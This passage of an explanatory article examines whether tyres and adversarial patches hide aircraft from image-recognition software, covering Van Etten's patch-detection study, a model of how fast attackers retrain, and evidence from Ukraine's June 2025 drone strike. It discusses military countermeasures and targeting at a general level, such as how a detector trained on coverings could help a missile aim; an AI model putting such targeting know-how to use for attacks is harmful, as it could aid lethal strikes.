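Adhikari and colleagues describe a similar surveillance system, in which software searches drone footage and passes only its detections to a human analyst. If the software misses a plane, the analyst never sees the image, however conspicuous the patch is.

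Even then, the benefit is limited because a parked aircraft stays where it is, so a missile could fall back on stored coordinates if its camera finds no match. The tyres would help most if the bomber had moved since the last satellite picture, or if the weapon needed the image to hit a particular part of it. The colours of a printed pattern also do not affect radar. Speaking about a potential conflict with China, General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force warned in 2024 that modern forces combine many networked sensors, so fooling one kind of camera may achieve little.

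### Photographing the tyres and training on them

An enemy can more easily train a detector to recognise a covering if it is conspicuous. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector to find ten existing patches made by Thys's and Adhikari's groups. It scored 0.999, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Finding a patch reveals that the object it was meant to hide is there. A missile trained to recognise the tyres on a bomber could use them to aim.

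Van Etten then made 24 new patches for road vehicles. On average they lowered the vehicle detector's score from 0.55 to 0.38, but a patch detector trained on ten of them scored 0.68 on all 24. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. He concludes that real camouflage should put stealth first. However, the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, one opaque and one slightly translucent, probably because they looked unlike the ones it had trained on. Software can therefore miss a pattern because it is new, even if it is obvious to a person.

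Moore's own point was about how long this takes. If users need six months to label new pictures and retrain a model, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Suppose an air force changes its covering every C days and the attacker needs R days to photograph the new one and retrain. If each new covering works until then, it protects the aircraft for a share of the time equal to

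the smaller of R and C, divided by C.

An air force can keep changing the covering on its aircraft, whereas an artist can't change cloaked pictures that are already in circulation. If the covering changes every 30 days, an attacker who needs 180 days to adapt never catches up, but one who needs 3 days faces an unfamiliar covering only 10% of the time. Tyres are cheap, but the ground crew has to clear them off before every flight.

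### The drone strike of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from nearby lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the SBU used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed. Video released by the SBU appears to show drones reaching aircraft with tyres on them.

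The SBU said that the drones combined human control with AI, and that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. A drone can follow a route without recognising a plane, and the SBU did not say in this account which aircraft, if any, the drones hit without a pilot.

The strike therefore shows that tyres do not reliably protect an aircraft from a drone steered by a person, though they may have reduced the damage in some cases. A pilot watching the video can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres and choose an uncovered spot to hit.

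It is weak evidence on whether tyres confuse software. The SBU chose which videos to publish and had reason to leave out any in which a drone failed to recognise its target. The drones also came in low and saw the aircraft partly from the side, while the tyres lay on top. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often drones under AI control hit covered and uncovered aircraft of the same type. Even that would not show how the tyres affect cruise missiles, the weapons they were most likely meant to counter.
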